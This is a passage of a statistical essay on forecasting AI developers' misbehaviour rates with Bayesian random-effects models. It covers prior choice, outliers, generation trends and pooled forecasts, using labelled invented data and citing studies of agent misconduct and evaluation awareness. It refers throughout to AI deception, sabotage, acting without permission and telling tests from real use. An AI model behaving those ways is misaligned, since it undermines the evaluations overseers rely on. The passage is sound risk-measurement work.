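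Röver and colleagues suggest 1.81 as a reference value for τ on the log-odds scale, because it is the standard deviation of the log-odds when groups' rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. For a rare behaviour, a τ that large would be extreme. At a τ of 5 and an average rate of 1.8%, 95% of developers would have rates between one in a million and 99.7%. The next table shows how much probability some priors with parameters set to 1 give to small, extreme and absurd values of τ.

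| Prior on the log-odds scale | τ below 0.2 | τ above 1.81 | τ above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 16% | 7% | under 0.0001% |
| Half-t, 4 degrees of freedom, scale 1 | 15% | 14% | 0.7% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 18% | 16% | 0.7% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 13% | 32% | 13% |
| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) on τ² | almost 0% | 26% | 4% |

Medical research gives two possible starting points for the scale. Röver and colleagues propose a half-normal prior with scale 0.5 for differences between treated and untreated patients, measured as log odds ratios. They use a scale of 1 for the log-odds of an outcome in a single group of patients, because the underlying rates usually vary more from trial to trial than treatment effects, which trials are designed to measure reliably.

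Their example of the wider prior uses four trials in ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. Between 5.7% and 14.9% of placebo patients went into remission. With the half-normal prior, the model predicted a remission rate of about 11% for the placebo group of a new trial, with a 95% range from 3% to 34%.

A developer's misbehaviour rate is more like a placebo rate than a treatment effect, because it comes from a single group with no comparison group. A scale of 1 is therefore the more natural of the two for developers, though neither value comes from data on AI.

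### The dispute over heavy tails

Supporters of heavy-tailed priors want protection against choosing a prior that is too narrow. Suppose an analyst uses a half-normal prior with scale 0.5, but six developers with perfectly measured log-odds have a standard deviation of 2. The half-normal density at τ = 2 is only 0.03% of its density at zero, so the prior pulls the estimate of τ well below 2. The table gives the posterior mode of τ under this prior and under two heavier-tailed priors with the same median.

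| Prior, all with median 0.34 | Most plausible τ when the observed spread is 2 |
|---|---|
| Half-normal | 1.30 |
| Half-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 1.52 |
| Half-Cauchy | 1.70 |

The half-Cauchy lets the analyst recover more easily from a poor guess, which is valuable for a risk forecast.

The argument against a heavy-tailed prior is that data from a few groups cannot rule out the large values it permits. Röver and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between robustness and "regularisation", which here means keeping implausible values out of the posterior. An analyst with data from many developers can have both, because the likelihood rules out the implausible values. With only five developers, the posterior will retain some of the probability that the half-Cauchy gives to a τ above 5, and the forecast will therefore give some probability to developers whose models misbehave nearly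 all the time.

The shape of the prior's tail may matter less in practice than either side suggests. Röver and colleagues reanalysed four studies of whether exercise shortens respiratory infections, measured in days of symptoms, and predicted the effect in a fifth. They tried half-normal priors with three scales, priors from other families with the same median as the half-normal with the middle scale, and a uniform prior.

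| Prior for τ | 95% range for a new study, in days | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.25 | −1.92 to −0.36 | 1.56 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | −2.50 to −0.05 | 2.45 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | −3.34 to 0.48 | 3.82 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.34 | −2.61 to 0.02 | 2.63 |
| Exponential, mean 0.49 | −2.65 to 0.04 | 2.69 |
| Uniform | −6.57 to 3.13 | 9.70 |

Replacing the half-normal with a half-Cauchy of the same median widened the range by 7%. Doubling the half-normal's scale widened it by 56%, and the uniform prior made it four times as wide. In another four-study example, on a treatment for heart failure, the half-Cauchy gave a slightly narrower range than the half-normal. This can happen because a half-Cauchy with the same median has a higher density near zero, which partly offsets the effect of its heavier tail.

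These results are good evidence that an analyst should spend more effort on the prior's scale than on its family. However, the studies in both examples agreed fairly well, so neither example tested a prior that was badly wrong. A 95% range also leaves out the most extreme 5% of predictions, where the families differ most. The choice of tail may therefore matter to a forecaster who needs the probability that a developer exceeds some very high rate. Röver and colleagues say that it remains to be seen how generally the finding holds.

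The comparison also depends on matching the medians. A half-Cauchy with scale 1 has a median of 1, whereas a half-normal with scale 1 has a median of 0.67. Switching from the half-normal to the half-Cauchy without changing the scale therefore raises the median by about half. To keep the median the same, the half-Cauchy needs a scale about two thirds as large.

A half-t prior is equivalent to a half-normal prior whose scale is uncertain, so one way to choose the degrees of freedom is to decide how uncertain that scale is. With four degrees of freedom, the standard deviation of the scale is about half its mean, and with ten it is about a quarter. The half-Cauchy, which has one degree of freedom, makes the scale so uncertain that it has no finite mean. Few analysts are that unsure when τ is measured in log-odds, since they know that a τ of 5 would be absurd.

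Polson and Scott consider giving the half-Cauchy's scale its own half-Cauchy prior, but admit that it is hard to know where to stop adding such priors. For five to eight developers, a half-normal prior or a half-t with around four degrees of freedom seems a better default than a half-Cauchy. The half-t's 95% range of group effects is only 19% wider than the half-normal's when both priors have the same median, and the half-t protects the forecast if the analyst has set the scale too low.

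### Several behaviours at the same developers

Evaluators often measure more than one behaviour, such as deception, sabotage and acting without permission. Each behaviour has its own τ, and six developers provide little information about any one τ. Gelman suggests estimating such parameters together by giving them a common half-Cauchy prior and estimating the prior's scale from the data.

He applied this to an agricultural-style experiment with nine sources of variation, most of them with only four degrees of freedom. With separate uniform priors, the intervals for several of the standard deviations included extremely high values. With the shared prior, most of the central estimates stayed about the same, but the upper ends of the intervals fell sharply. The estimated scale of the shared prior was 1.8, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 5.1. The prior's heavy tail helps here because it lets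 most of the standard deviations be small while a few are large.

For AI developers, the method would let the results on eight well-measured behaviours limit the plausible τ for a ninth. It assumes that τ is broadly similar across behaviours, and the contrast between the vending-machine emails and the game-programming benchmark gives some reason to doubt that. The same six companies also appear in every comparison, so if one company is unusually careless about everything, it will increase the spread for all nine behaviours. If the model treats those nine spreads as independent evidence, its estimates will be too precise.

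## How the prior changes the predicted risk for a new developer

Suppose a regulator wants to know the probability that a seventh developer's models misbehave in more than 10% of cases, and the probability that they misbehave in more than half. Both probabilities depend on the prior for τ as well as the six invented measurements, but the prior affects the second probability far more than the first.

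### From six measurements to a forecast

With six developers, standard errors of 0.4 and a flat prior on μ, the marginal likelihood given earlier becomes

L(τ) ∝ v^(−2.5) × exp(−1.84/v), with v = τ² + 0.16.

The 2.5 is half the five degrees of freedom, and the 1.84 is half the sum of squared deviations, 3.68. This function peaks at τ = 0.76. At τ = 2 it is still about a tenth of its peak height, so the probability of values near 2 depends a good deal on the prior.

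If τ were known, the new developer's log-odds would have a normal distribution with mean −4 and variance τ² + v/6. The v/6 allows for error in the estimated average. This gives the following exceedance probabilities:

| τ | Probability of a rate above 10% | Probability of a rate above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 0.76 | 1.6% | 0.00009% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 0.013% |
| 2 | 20% | 3.2% |
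| 3 | 29% | 11% |

Since τ is unknown, the forecaster averages the exceedance probability over its possible values. One way is to calculate the posterior at closely spaced values of τ, rescale the results to add up to 1, and use them as weights. Repeating this for every threshold gives the whole predictive distribution, a mixture of normal distributions with different widths.

Röver's software works in much the same way. In an example with six medical trials, it approximated the distribution of the average effect with a mixture of 17 normal distributions. The alternative, drawing random values from the posterior, adds noise, which is a serious problem for rare outcomes. If the true exceedance probability is 0.009%, an analyst who takes 4,000 draws should expect fewer than one to lie above the threshold.

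### Four priors compared

The next table applies four of the priors described earlier to the same six measurements.

| Prior for τ | Posterior median of τ | Probability that τ exceeds 2 | 95% range, new developer's rate | Rate above 10% | Rate above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.002% | 0.4% to 8.1% | 1.5% | 0.009% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.79 | 0.6% | 0.2% to 12% | 3.6% | 0.12% |
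| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 0.79 | 1.7% | 0.2% to 13% | 4.0% | 0.22% |
| Uniform | 0.93 | 6.7% | 0.1% to 21% | 6.6% | 0.78% |

The highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of about 4.5 at the 10% threshold and about 85 at the 50% threshold. A regulator who objected only if the probability of exceeding 10% was above one in twenty would accept the new developer under the first three priors and object under the uniform prior. If the limit was instead a one-in-a-thousand probability of exceeding 50%, the regulator would accept the developer only under the narrower half-normal prior.

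The two priors in the middle rows give the same posterior median for τ and nearly the same 95% range. They also give similar probabilities that the new developer's risk exceeds 10%, but the half-Cauchy's probability for exceeding 50% is almost twice the half-normal's. Under the half-Cauchy, values of τ above 2 have a posterior probability of only 1.7%, but they account for about half of the probability of exceeding 50%. Under the half-normal with scale 1, they account for about a quarter. A report that gave only the median and 95% range of τ would not show this difference.

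Part of the difference comes from the half-Cauchy's higher prior median. With its scale reduced to 0.67 to match the half-normal's median, its forecasts become 3.4% at the nearer threshold and 0.17% at the farther one, compared with 3.6% and 0.12% for the half-normal. Reducing the half-normal's scale from 1 to 0.5 cuts the probability of exceeding 50% by a factor of 13. Röver and colleagues found that a prior's scale affected 95% ranges much more than its shape did, and in this example the same is true well beyond the 95% range.

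Using a single estimate of τ does not avoid the problem. With τ fixed at 0.76, the probability of exceeding 10% is 1.6%, close to the result from the narrowest prior. The probability of exceeding 50% is less than one in a million, about a hundredth of what that prior gives. An analyst who compared the single estimate with a Bayesian model only at 10% would find good agreement and might wrongly trust the estimate at 50%.

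#### Evidence from simulations

Simulations offer some guidance on which of these forecasts to believe. *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (Hamaguchi, Noma and colleagues, 2019) measured the coverage of 95% ranges for a new study under 11 priors, using 10,000 simulated meta-analyses for each of many settings. With fewer than ten studies, no prior gave accurate coverage in every setting.

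In simulations with seven studies, the uniform prior's ranges contained the true effect more than 95% of the time at every value of τ tested. The inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior's ranges contained it less than 95% of the time once the studies differed appreciably. This suggests that the uniform prior's 6.6% in the table is too high, at least if τ is modest. The largest τ in the simulations was 0.45. The 11 priors tested did not include a half-normal or a half-Cauchy, so the results do not help in choosing between the other three rows.

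Hamaguchi and colleagues also reanalysed a published review of 22 trials of antidepressants for pain in fibromyalgia. With six of the priors, the range predicted for a new trial included the possibility of no effect, and with five it did not. So even with 22 studies, the prior can change a conclusion when one end of the range is close to the value of interest.

Röver and colleagues explain that a 95% Bayesian range has the right coverage on average over the prior, but not for every value of τ. Coverage is too high when the true τ is at the low end of the prior and too low when it is at the high end. The half-normal prior with scale 0.5 gives τ only about a 5% chance of being above 1. If the true τ for frontier developers is above 1, forecasts based on this prior will tend to understate the risk, and the forecaster couldn't tell this from the table.

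#### What six developers are worth in tests of a seventh

Röver and colleagues also describe how to express a forecast as an equivalent number of observations. In their example of four ulcerative colitis trials, the placebo groups contained 363 patients, but the prediction for a new trial's placebo group contained only about as much information as data from 21 patients in that trial.

The same calculation works for developers. If a developer's true rate is 1.8%, n tests estimate its log-odds with a standard error of about 7.5/√n. Under the half-normal prior with scale 0.5, the predictive distribution for the seventh developer has a standard deviation of 0.77, which makes it about as precise as an estimate from 95 tests. Under the uniform prior, the standard deviation is 1.37, equivalent to about 30 tests.

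The six original measurements would have taken around 2,800 tests. The comparison is rough, because 30 tests of a developer with a 1.8% rate would more often than not find no bad cases. Even so, it suggests that the regulator would learn at least as much from a hundred tests of the new developer's own model as from everything known about the other six developers.

### Why the average rate is higher than the typical rate

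All four forecasts are centred on log-odds of −4, so the median rate for a new developer is 1.8%. The expected rate is higher because developers above the median raise it by more than those below reduce it.

When a behaviour is rare, its rate is almost equal to its odds, which are e^θ for a developer with log-odds θ. If θ has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², the average of e^θ is exp(μ + τ²/2). The average rate is therefore about exp(τ²/2) times the rate at the average log-odds.

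| τ | exp(τ²/2) | Average rate from this factor | Actual average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1.07 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.76 | 1.33 | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 1.5 | 3.08 | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| 2.07 | 8.52 | 15% | 7.1% |

The approximation is good up to a τ of about 1. Above that, it overestimates the rate, because odds can grow without limit but a rate cannot exceed 100%.

The difference matters when a forecaster wants a total count. If each developer's models carry out a million tasks in total, the typical rate gives 18,000 bad cases per developer. The correct expected count is about 23,000 with τ at 0.76 and about 71,000 with τ at 2.07. When τ is large, much of the total comes from a few developers with very high rates.

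After averaging over the posterior for τ as well, the new developer's expected rates under the four priors are 2.4%, 2.9%, 3.0% and 3.8%, in the order of the table. These are much closer together than the exceedance probabilities. The choice of prior therefore matters less to someone planning for the total number of incidents than to someone who wants to know whether the new developer could be dangerously bad.

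#### Infinite expected odds

Unlike the expected rate, the expected odds for the new developer are infinite under the half-Cauchy. For a given τ, the expected odds are exp(−4 + (τ² + v/6)/2), which grows roughly as exp(0.58τ²), while the posterior density for τ falls only as 1/τ⁷. The product of the two eventually rises without limit, so the area under it, which gives the overall expected odds, is infinite.

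The uniform prior also gives infinite expected odds for a new developer. So does the half-normal with scale 1, because its density falls as exp(−0.5τ²), which is slightly too slow. With six developers and a flat prior on μ, a half-normal gives finite expected odds only if its scale is below about 0.93, and a scale of 0.5 is well below that limit.

The expected rate is finite under all four priors because no developer's rate can exceed 1. An infinite expectation for the odds is therefore no reason to predict disaster or reject a prior, but it does make average odds a poor summary of a forecast. The average of simulated odds is always finite, but a few extreme draws determine it, and it tends to jump upward as the number of draws increases. Converting each draw to a rate before averaging avoids this problem.

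### When a larger τ is not the cautious choice

Röver and colleagues suggest that overestimating τ is often the "conservative" error, because it widens the ranges for the average and for a new study. By the same reasoning, a forecaster unsure which prior to use might pick the one that gives the largest τ. That choice works for the regulator's question about a seventh developer but can be reckless for other questions.

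The table compares the lower limit, the point estimate and the upper limit of τ from the original data.

| | τ = 0.36 | τ = 0.76 | τ = 2.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate, Developer A | 1.1% | 0.71% | 0.57% |
| Probability that Developer A's rate is below 1% | 42% | 83% | 92% |
| Estimated rate, Developer F | 3.0% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Probability that a new developer's rate is above 10% | 0.001% | 1.6% | 21% |
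| Probability that a new developer's rate is above 1% | 92% | 76% | 60% |

Partial pooling raises Developer A's estimate well above its measured 0.5% when τ is small, but barely changes it when τ is large. If Developer A needed to show that its rate was below 1%, the largest τ would give it the strongest case. A cautious evaluator would therefore use a small τ to estimate Developer A's rate and a large τ to predict the new developer's risk.

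The last row shows that a large τ can make even a new developer look better. The average developer's rate of 1.8% is already above the 1% threshold, so a wider distribution puts more developers below it. When the threshold is below the average, a small τ is the pessimistic choice.

Choosing a separate τ for each question would be hard to defend, because the answers would rest on contradictory assumptions about the same industry. Averaging over one posterior for τ keeps them consistent. The prior matters much less for Developer A than for the new developer. Developer A's estimated rate is 0.79% under the half-normal prior with scale 0.5 and 0.68% under the uniform prior, so the estimate depends mostly on its own measurements.

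### One outlying developer

The analysis so far assumes that developers' true log-odds follow a normal distribution. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018), which proposes a more accurate range for small numbers of studies, notes that all such ranges depend on this assumption and that it may be false. It could fail for frontier developers if most had similar training methods and similar rates, but one had a serious flaw in its training or almost no safety staff.

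Suppose Developer F's measured log-odds had been −1.0 instead of −2.8 (a rate of 27% instead of 5.7%), with the same standard error and no change at the other five developers. The average log-odds would rise from −4.0 to −3.7, and the estimate of τ would almost double, from 0.76 to 1.41. Without Developer F, the estimate of τ is 0.57.

A common check for outliers, which flags values more than two or three standard deviations from the mean, would not flag Developer F. Its result is only 1.85 sample standard deviations from the mean, because that result itself inflates the standard deviation. In a set of six values, none can be more than 2.04 sample standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

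#### What a normal distribution does with the outlier

A normal distribution is symmetric, so one very bad developer widens the forecast in both directions. The next table gives forecasts for a seventh developer. The first two rows use a τ fixed at its estimate.

| Data and model | Rate above 10% | Rate above 50% | Rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, normal distribution | 1.6% | 0.00009% | 0.03% |
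| Developer F at 27%, normal distribution | 16% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Developer F at 27%, two types of developer | 15% | 2.6% | 0.002% |

In the second row, a very bad result at Developer F multiplies the predicted probability that the next developer will be exceptionally safe by about 70. It also lowers Developer A's estimated rate from 0.71% to 0.61%, because a larger τ means less pooling. Neither change makes sense if the problem is specific to Developer F.

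The third row assumes two types of developer. Five sixths are ordinary, with the mean and spread of the five unremarkable developers. The other sixth are centred on 27%, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The forecast at 10% barely changes, the probability of exceeding 50% triples, and the spurious chance of an exceptionally safe developer disappears.

This model is more believable, but it needs numbers that the data cannot provide. With one outlier among six developers, the exact 95% interval for the true share of outlying developers runs from 0.4% to 64%. The standard deviation of 1 is an assumption, because how much outliers differ from one another cannot be estimated from a single outlier.

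#### Alternatives to the normal distribution

Medical statisticians have proposed alternatives to the normal distribution for random effects. *Meta-analysis models relaxing the random effects normality assumption* (Panagiotopoulou, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2024) identifies 24 in 27 articles, including heavy-tailed and skewed distributions and mixtures of two or more groups of studies. It also compares 15 models in simulations of 22 scenarios. The models differed little in the bias of their estimated averages but more in coverage. When the studies varied widely, every model's estimate of the average was substantially biased.

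Several of these models reduce the influence of outlying studies on the average. One mixture gives ordinary and outlying studies the same mean but different variances, so the outliers count for less in estimating that mean. This is sensible for estimating the typical effect of a treatment. In a risk forecast, however, the outlier may be the main evidence of danger, and a forecaster who used only the ordinary group's variance to predict the next developer would discard it.

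The simplest alternative is to replace the normal distribution with a t distribution. Suppose μ is known to be −4 and τ, the standard deviation between developers, is known to be 0.76. The share of developers with rates above 10% is then 0.9% under a normal distribution and 1.4% under a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. The share with rates above 50% is one in 15 million under the normal distribution and about one in 1,200 under the t distribution. So even if we knew τ exactly, the predicted share above 50% would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

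Enough real data can show the shape of the distribution. Noma, Nagashima and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-analysis using flexible random-effects distribution models*, reanalysed 25 trials of weight-loss programmes for people with fatty liver disease. Most trials found modest differences in weight, and some found much larger ones. A normal distribution gave a probability of 0.84 that a new trial's programme would reduce weight, with a 95% range from a loss of 10.7 kg to a gain of 3.7 kg. The two best-fitting skewed distributions gave probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95, and their ranges allowed larger losses but almost no gain. As in the example of Developer F, using a normal distribution meant wrongly counting large effects in one direction as evidence for effects in the other.

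Noma and colleagues had 25 trials, whereas the invented data has six developers. They recommend flexible distributions at least as a sensitivity check, but warn that methods that estimate the distribution's shape freely would often be unstable with the small numbers of studies typical in medicine. With so few developers, a forecaster can try a t distribution or a mixture to see how much the prediction changes, but cannot expect the data to show which distribution is right.

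Uncertainty about τ and a heavy-tailed distribution of developers also affect a single forecast similarly. The t distribution gives a 0.09% chance of a rate above 50%, which is between the 0.009% and 0.12% from normally distributed developers with the two half-normal priors on τ. Evaluators could distinguish the two explanations only by testing more developers. If τ is large, the new results should be widely scattered, whereas under a heavy-tailed distribution most should be close to the average, with an occasional developer far away.

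## Forecasts across several generations and several developers

The forecasts so far were for one untested developer at today's level of risk. A regulator may also ask how risky that developer will be several model generations from now, or whether any of several new developers will be dangerous. Forecasting later generations requires a second standard deviation, because developers can differ in how fast their rates are changing as well as in the rates themselves.

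### Developers with different trends

The two-level model extends to several generations by giving each developer its own straight line. If h counts generations from the current one, developer j's true log-odds are

θ_j(h) = μ + βh + a_j + b_j h.

Here β is the average change per generation, a_j is the developer's departure from the average level today, and b_j is its departure from the average trend. Statisticians call b_j a random slope. The standard deviation of a_j is τ, as before, and that of b_j is τ_b. *Multilevel models for continuous outcomes* (2019) uses the same model for pupils' mathematics scores, giving each pupil a starting score and a rate of improvement.

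The variance between developers h generations ahead is the variance of a_j + b_j h:

τ² + 2hρττ_b + h²τ_b²,

where ρ is the correlation between level and slope. If ρ is positive, the developers with the highest rates today also tend to have the least favourable trends, so the gaps widen from the start. If it is negative, developers converge for a while, but their lines eventually cross and spread apart again. *The Design of Observational Longitudinal Studies* (2022) describes the same pattern in studies that follow people over time, where the variance is a quadratic function of time and the slope variance sets its curvature.

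Because τ_b² is multiplied by h², errors in τ_b affect the forecast more at longer distances. If ρ is zero, overestimating τ² by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the predicted variance at every distance. Overestimating τ_b² by 0.1 also adds 0.1 one generation ahead, but it adds 0.9 at three generations and 2.5 at five. Capability forecasts have a similar problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which extrapolates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, notes that distant forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling rate than to constant factors.

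### Three generations ahead

Suppose evaluators have tested four successive generations at each of six developers, with a standard error of 0.4 for every measurement. The standard error of each developer's fitted slope is 0.4 divided by the square root of the sum of the generations' squared distances from their midpoint. The distances are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their squares add up to 5, so the standard error is 0.4/√5, or about 0.18.

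If the six estimated slopes have a standard deviation of 0.25, subtracting the measurement error leaves a point estimate for τ_b of about 0.17. The chi-square calculation used earlier for τ gives a 95% interval from 0 to about 0.59. The data are therefore compatible with identical trends, but also with very different ones. At the upper limit, a developer whose slope is one standard deviation above average would, after three generations, have odds of misbehaving nearly six times those of a developer with the average slope.

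The table shows the probability that an untested developer's rate exceeds 10%, assuming that the average stays at log-odds of −4, τ is 0.76, ρ is zero, and the estimated averages are exact.

| Generations ahead | τ_b = 0 | τ_b = 0.17 | τ_b = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 6.0% | 28% |

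The 0.9% is lower than the 1.6% calculated earlier for the same τ because this example ignores error in the estimated average. The choice of τ_b changes the probability by a factor of about three for the next generation, and by a factor of about 20 three generations ahead.

The other assumptions matter too. The next table changes them one at a time, keeping τ_b at 0.17 and the forecast at three generations.

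| Change to the assumptions | Probability of a rate above 10% |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.5% |
| Average log-odds rise by 0.25 per generation | 13% |
| Average log-odds fall by 0.25 per generation | 0.3% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 5.3% |
| ρ = −0.5 | 0.4% |
| Allow for error in the average level and trend | 4.3% |

Six developers are too few to rule out any of these changes. Even if their average slope were exactly zero, its 95% interval would run from about −0.26 to +0.26. The estimate of ρ is even less precise. With six developers and an observed correlation of zero, the usual 95% interval for the true correlation runs from −0.81 to +0.81. Measurement error also distorts the observed correlation. An unusually high result for the latest generation raises both the fitted current level and the fitted slope, so the errors in the two have a correlation of 0.80.

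The straight line is an assumption, since a model may be better or worse than its developer's trend suggests. If models scatter around their developers' lines with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of each slope rises from 0.18 to 0.25. The estimated slopes would then differ by no more than we would expect from chance, so the estimate of τ_b would be zero. But its upper limit would fall only from 0.59 to 0.56, so the pessimistic forecast would barely change.

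Differing trends also lower r, the correlation between a tested developer's departures from the average in different generations. Between today and three generations ahead, r is 0.82 when τ_b is 0.17 and 0.40 when τ_b is 0.59.

### Evidence that trends differ

Several comparisons of older and newer models suggest that τ_b is above zero. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared predecessor and successor models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The misconduct rate fell in five families and rose in four. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 points for GPT, and both 95% intervals excluded zero.

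Those two increases are good evidence that a new model can be worse than the one it replaces, but weaker evidence about long-run trends, because two generations give only one change per family. If each generation's estimate has a standard error of 0.4 on the log-odds scale, a slope from two generations has a standard error of 0.57, about three times that of a slope from four. The nine product families also come from fewer than nine developers. Two of them are Qwen models, of which the larger improved and the smaller got worse.

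*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared two generations of models from each of four developers, using harmful requests made in text alone or with images. The overall share of successful attacks rose by 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. The average change was a rise of 1.5%, so a single industry trend would have described none of the four well.

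Claude was the safest family in that study and became more vulnerable, while Pixtral was the riskiest and improved. That could mean ρ is negative and developers are converging, but chance could produce the same pattern. A family that does unusually well by chance in the first round tends to look worse in the second, even if its true rate has not changed.

AEI's *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment* reports that misalignment fell substantially over 2025 in tests with Petri, an automated auditing agent. It credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress but calls xAI "a different story altogether". This summary is secondhand, but it fits the other evidence that developers do not all follow the same trend.

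#### Capability and safety within organisations

In their audit, Wang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between models' scores on general-knowledge tests and their safety for each of the six organisations with at least four models in the expanded panel. A positive value means an organisation's more capable models tended to be safer.

| Organisation | Models | Correlation, misalignment test | Correlation, jailbreak test |
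|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

If these correlations reflect real differences, a forecaster who expected more capable models to be safer would be right about Anthropic and OpenAI and wrong about Mistral. The averages, weighted by the number of models, are −0.14 for misalignment and +0.26 for jailbreak safety, and they do not show most of this variation.

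The samples are too small to establish the differences. Four models can appear in 24 orders, so a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance one time in 12. With five models, a correlation at least as strong as Qwen's −0.90, in either direction, would also arise by chance one time in 12. For OpenAI, which has the most models, an approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.20 to +0.91. None of the six misalignment correlations would be statistically significant at the 5% level if tested separately.

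Taken together, the six correlations are a little more persuasive. If capability were unrelated to misalignment at every organisation, correlations from samples of these sizes would have a standard deviation of about 0.52. The observed standard deviation is 0.74, which is weak evidence of real differences between organisations. For jailbreak safety, it is 0.61, which chance could easily explain. Both comparisons treat an organisation's models as independent, although they may share data and training methods.

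Even reliable correlations would not provide an estimate of τ_b, because they relate safety to knowledge scores, whereas τ_b describes change from one generation to the next. A rank correlation also does not measure how steeply safety changes with knowledge. Anthropic's models nearly all scored close to the maximum for safety, so their correlation of +0.71 may reflect very small differences. Wang and colleagues add that some organisations' models cover only a narrow range of capability. Qwen's switch from −0.90 to +0.80 also suggests that a trend in one behaviour may not carry over to another.

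Few developers have enough tested models to fit a slope. Anthropic (2026) tested 14 models from six developers for misaligned behaviour in simulated tasks. Six of the models were Anthropic's own, three were Google's and two were OpenAI's. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had one each, so an analyst could fit slopes for only three developers. Even if those three slopes were measured perfectly, the upper 95% limit for τ_b would be 6.3 times their standard deviation.

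### When several new developers enter

Suppose five new developers are about to release models, and a regulator wants to know the probability that at least one has a misbehaviour rate above 10%. The developers are not independent in this forecast, so the regulator cannot use the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each developer's probability of exceeding the threshold and N is the number of developers.

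If the forecaster knew μ and τ, the new developers would be independent draws from the common distribution. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (2025) makes the same assumption about future studies. Since μ and τ are unknown, an error in either one affects all five forecasts together. If τ is larger than expected, for example, every new developer is more likely to exceed the threshold.

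Suppose τ is equally likely to be so small that no developer exceeds the threshold or large enough that each has a 20% chance of doing so. The probability for any one developer is then 10%, and the formula gives 41% for at least one of five. But the probability of at least one is zero if τ is small and 67% if τ is large, so the correct answer is the average of the two, 34%.

The same argument applies to any posterior for μ and τ. Because (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p, its average is never smaller than its value at the average p. Using the average p therefore underestimates the chance that every developer stays below the threshold and overestimates the chance that at least one exceeds it.

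For the six invented developers, the correct method is to calculate 1 − (1 − p)^N for each pair of values of μ and τ, then average the results over the posterior. The table compares this average with the formula's result for two of the priors used earlier.

| | Half-normal prior, scale 1 | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| One new developer above 10% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| At least one of five | 14% | 23% |
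| At least one of five, if independent | 17% | 29% |
| At least one of ten | 23% | 34% |
| At least one of ten, if independent | 31% | 49% |

The overstatement grows with the number of developers and with the uncertainty about τ. It is modest for five developers and smaller than the difference between the two priors.

The independence formula understates the chance that several developers have high rates at once, so it is not always the cautious choice. Under the half-normal prior, the probability that two particular new developers both have true rates above 10% is about 0.5%, nearly four times what independence implies. If the regulator learned that one new developer's true rate was above 10%, the probability for the next would rise from 3.6% to about 14%.

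The formula also gives too low an answer if the forecaster calculates p from a single estimate of τ. With τ fixed at 0.76, p is 1.6% and the formula gives about 8% for five developers, when the correct answer is 14%. The error in p is then larger than the opposite error from assuming independence.

New developers may depend on each other in ways the statistical model omits. If several train their systems on the outputs of the same older system, the new systems may share its faults even when μ and τ are known. Successive generations from one developer are also closely related, because they share a_j and b_j. A forecaster who counted three generations from each of five developers as 15 independent chances would probably overstate the risk that at least one exceeds the threshold, and would do so by more than the table does.

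### Published forecasts that pool developers

Published forecasts of safety-relevant behaviour rarely include a term for differences between developers, and those covered here include none for differences in their trends.

The clearest example is a study of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) measured how well a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using a model's internal activity. It covered 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, fitted one power law across four model families, and concluded that the law "enables forecasting deceptive behavior in future larger models".

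The law includes no family effect, because Chaudhary and colleagues judged the differences between families to be minor. But they left Qwen out of the main analysis, citing anomalous patterns and reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. Their appendix shows that awareness did not increase with size in Qwen. There may have been good reasons to distrust the Qwen results, but excluding the family that broke the trend also made the families look more alike. A forecast for a new family should allow for the chance that it behaves like Qwen.

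In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested the law on 11 models, with more sizes in some families. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Scores, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
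| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 |

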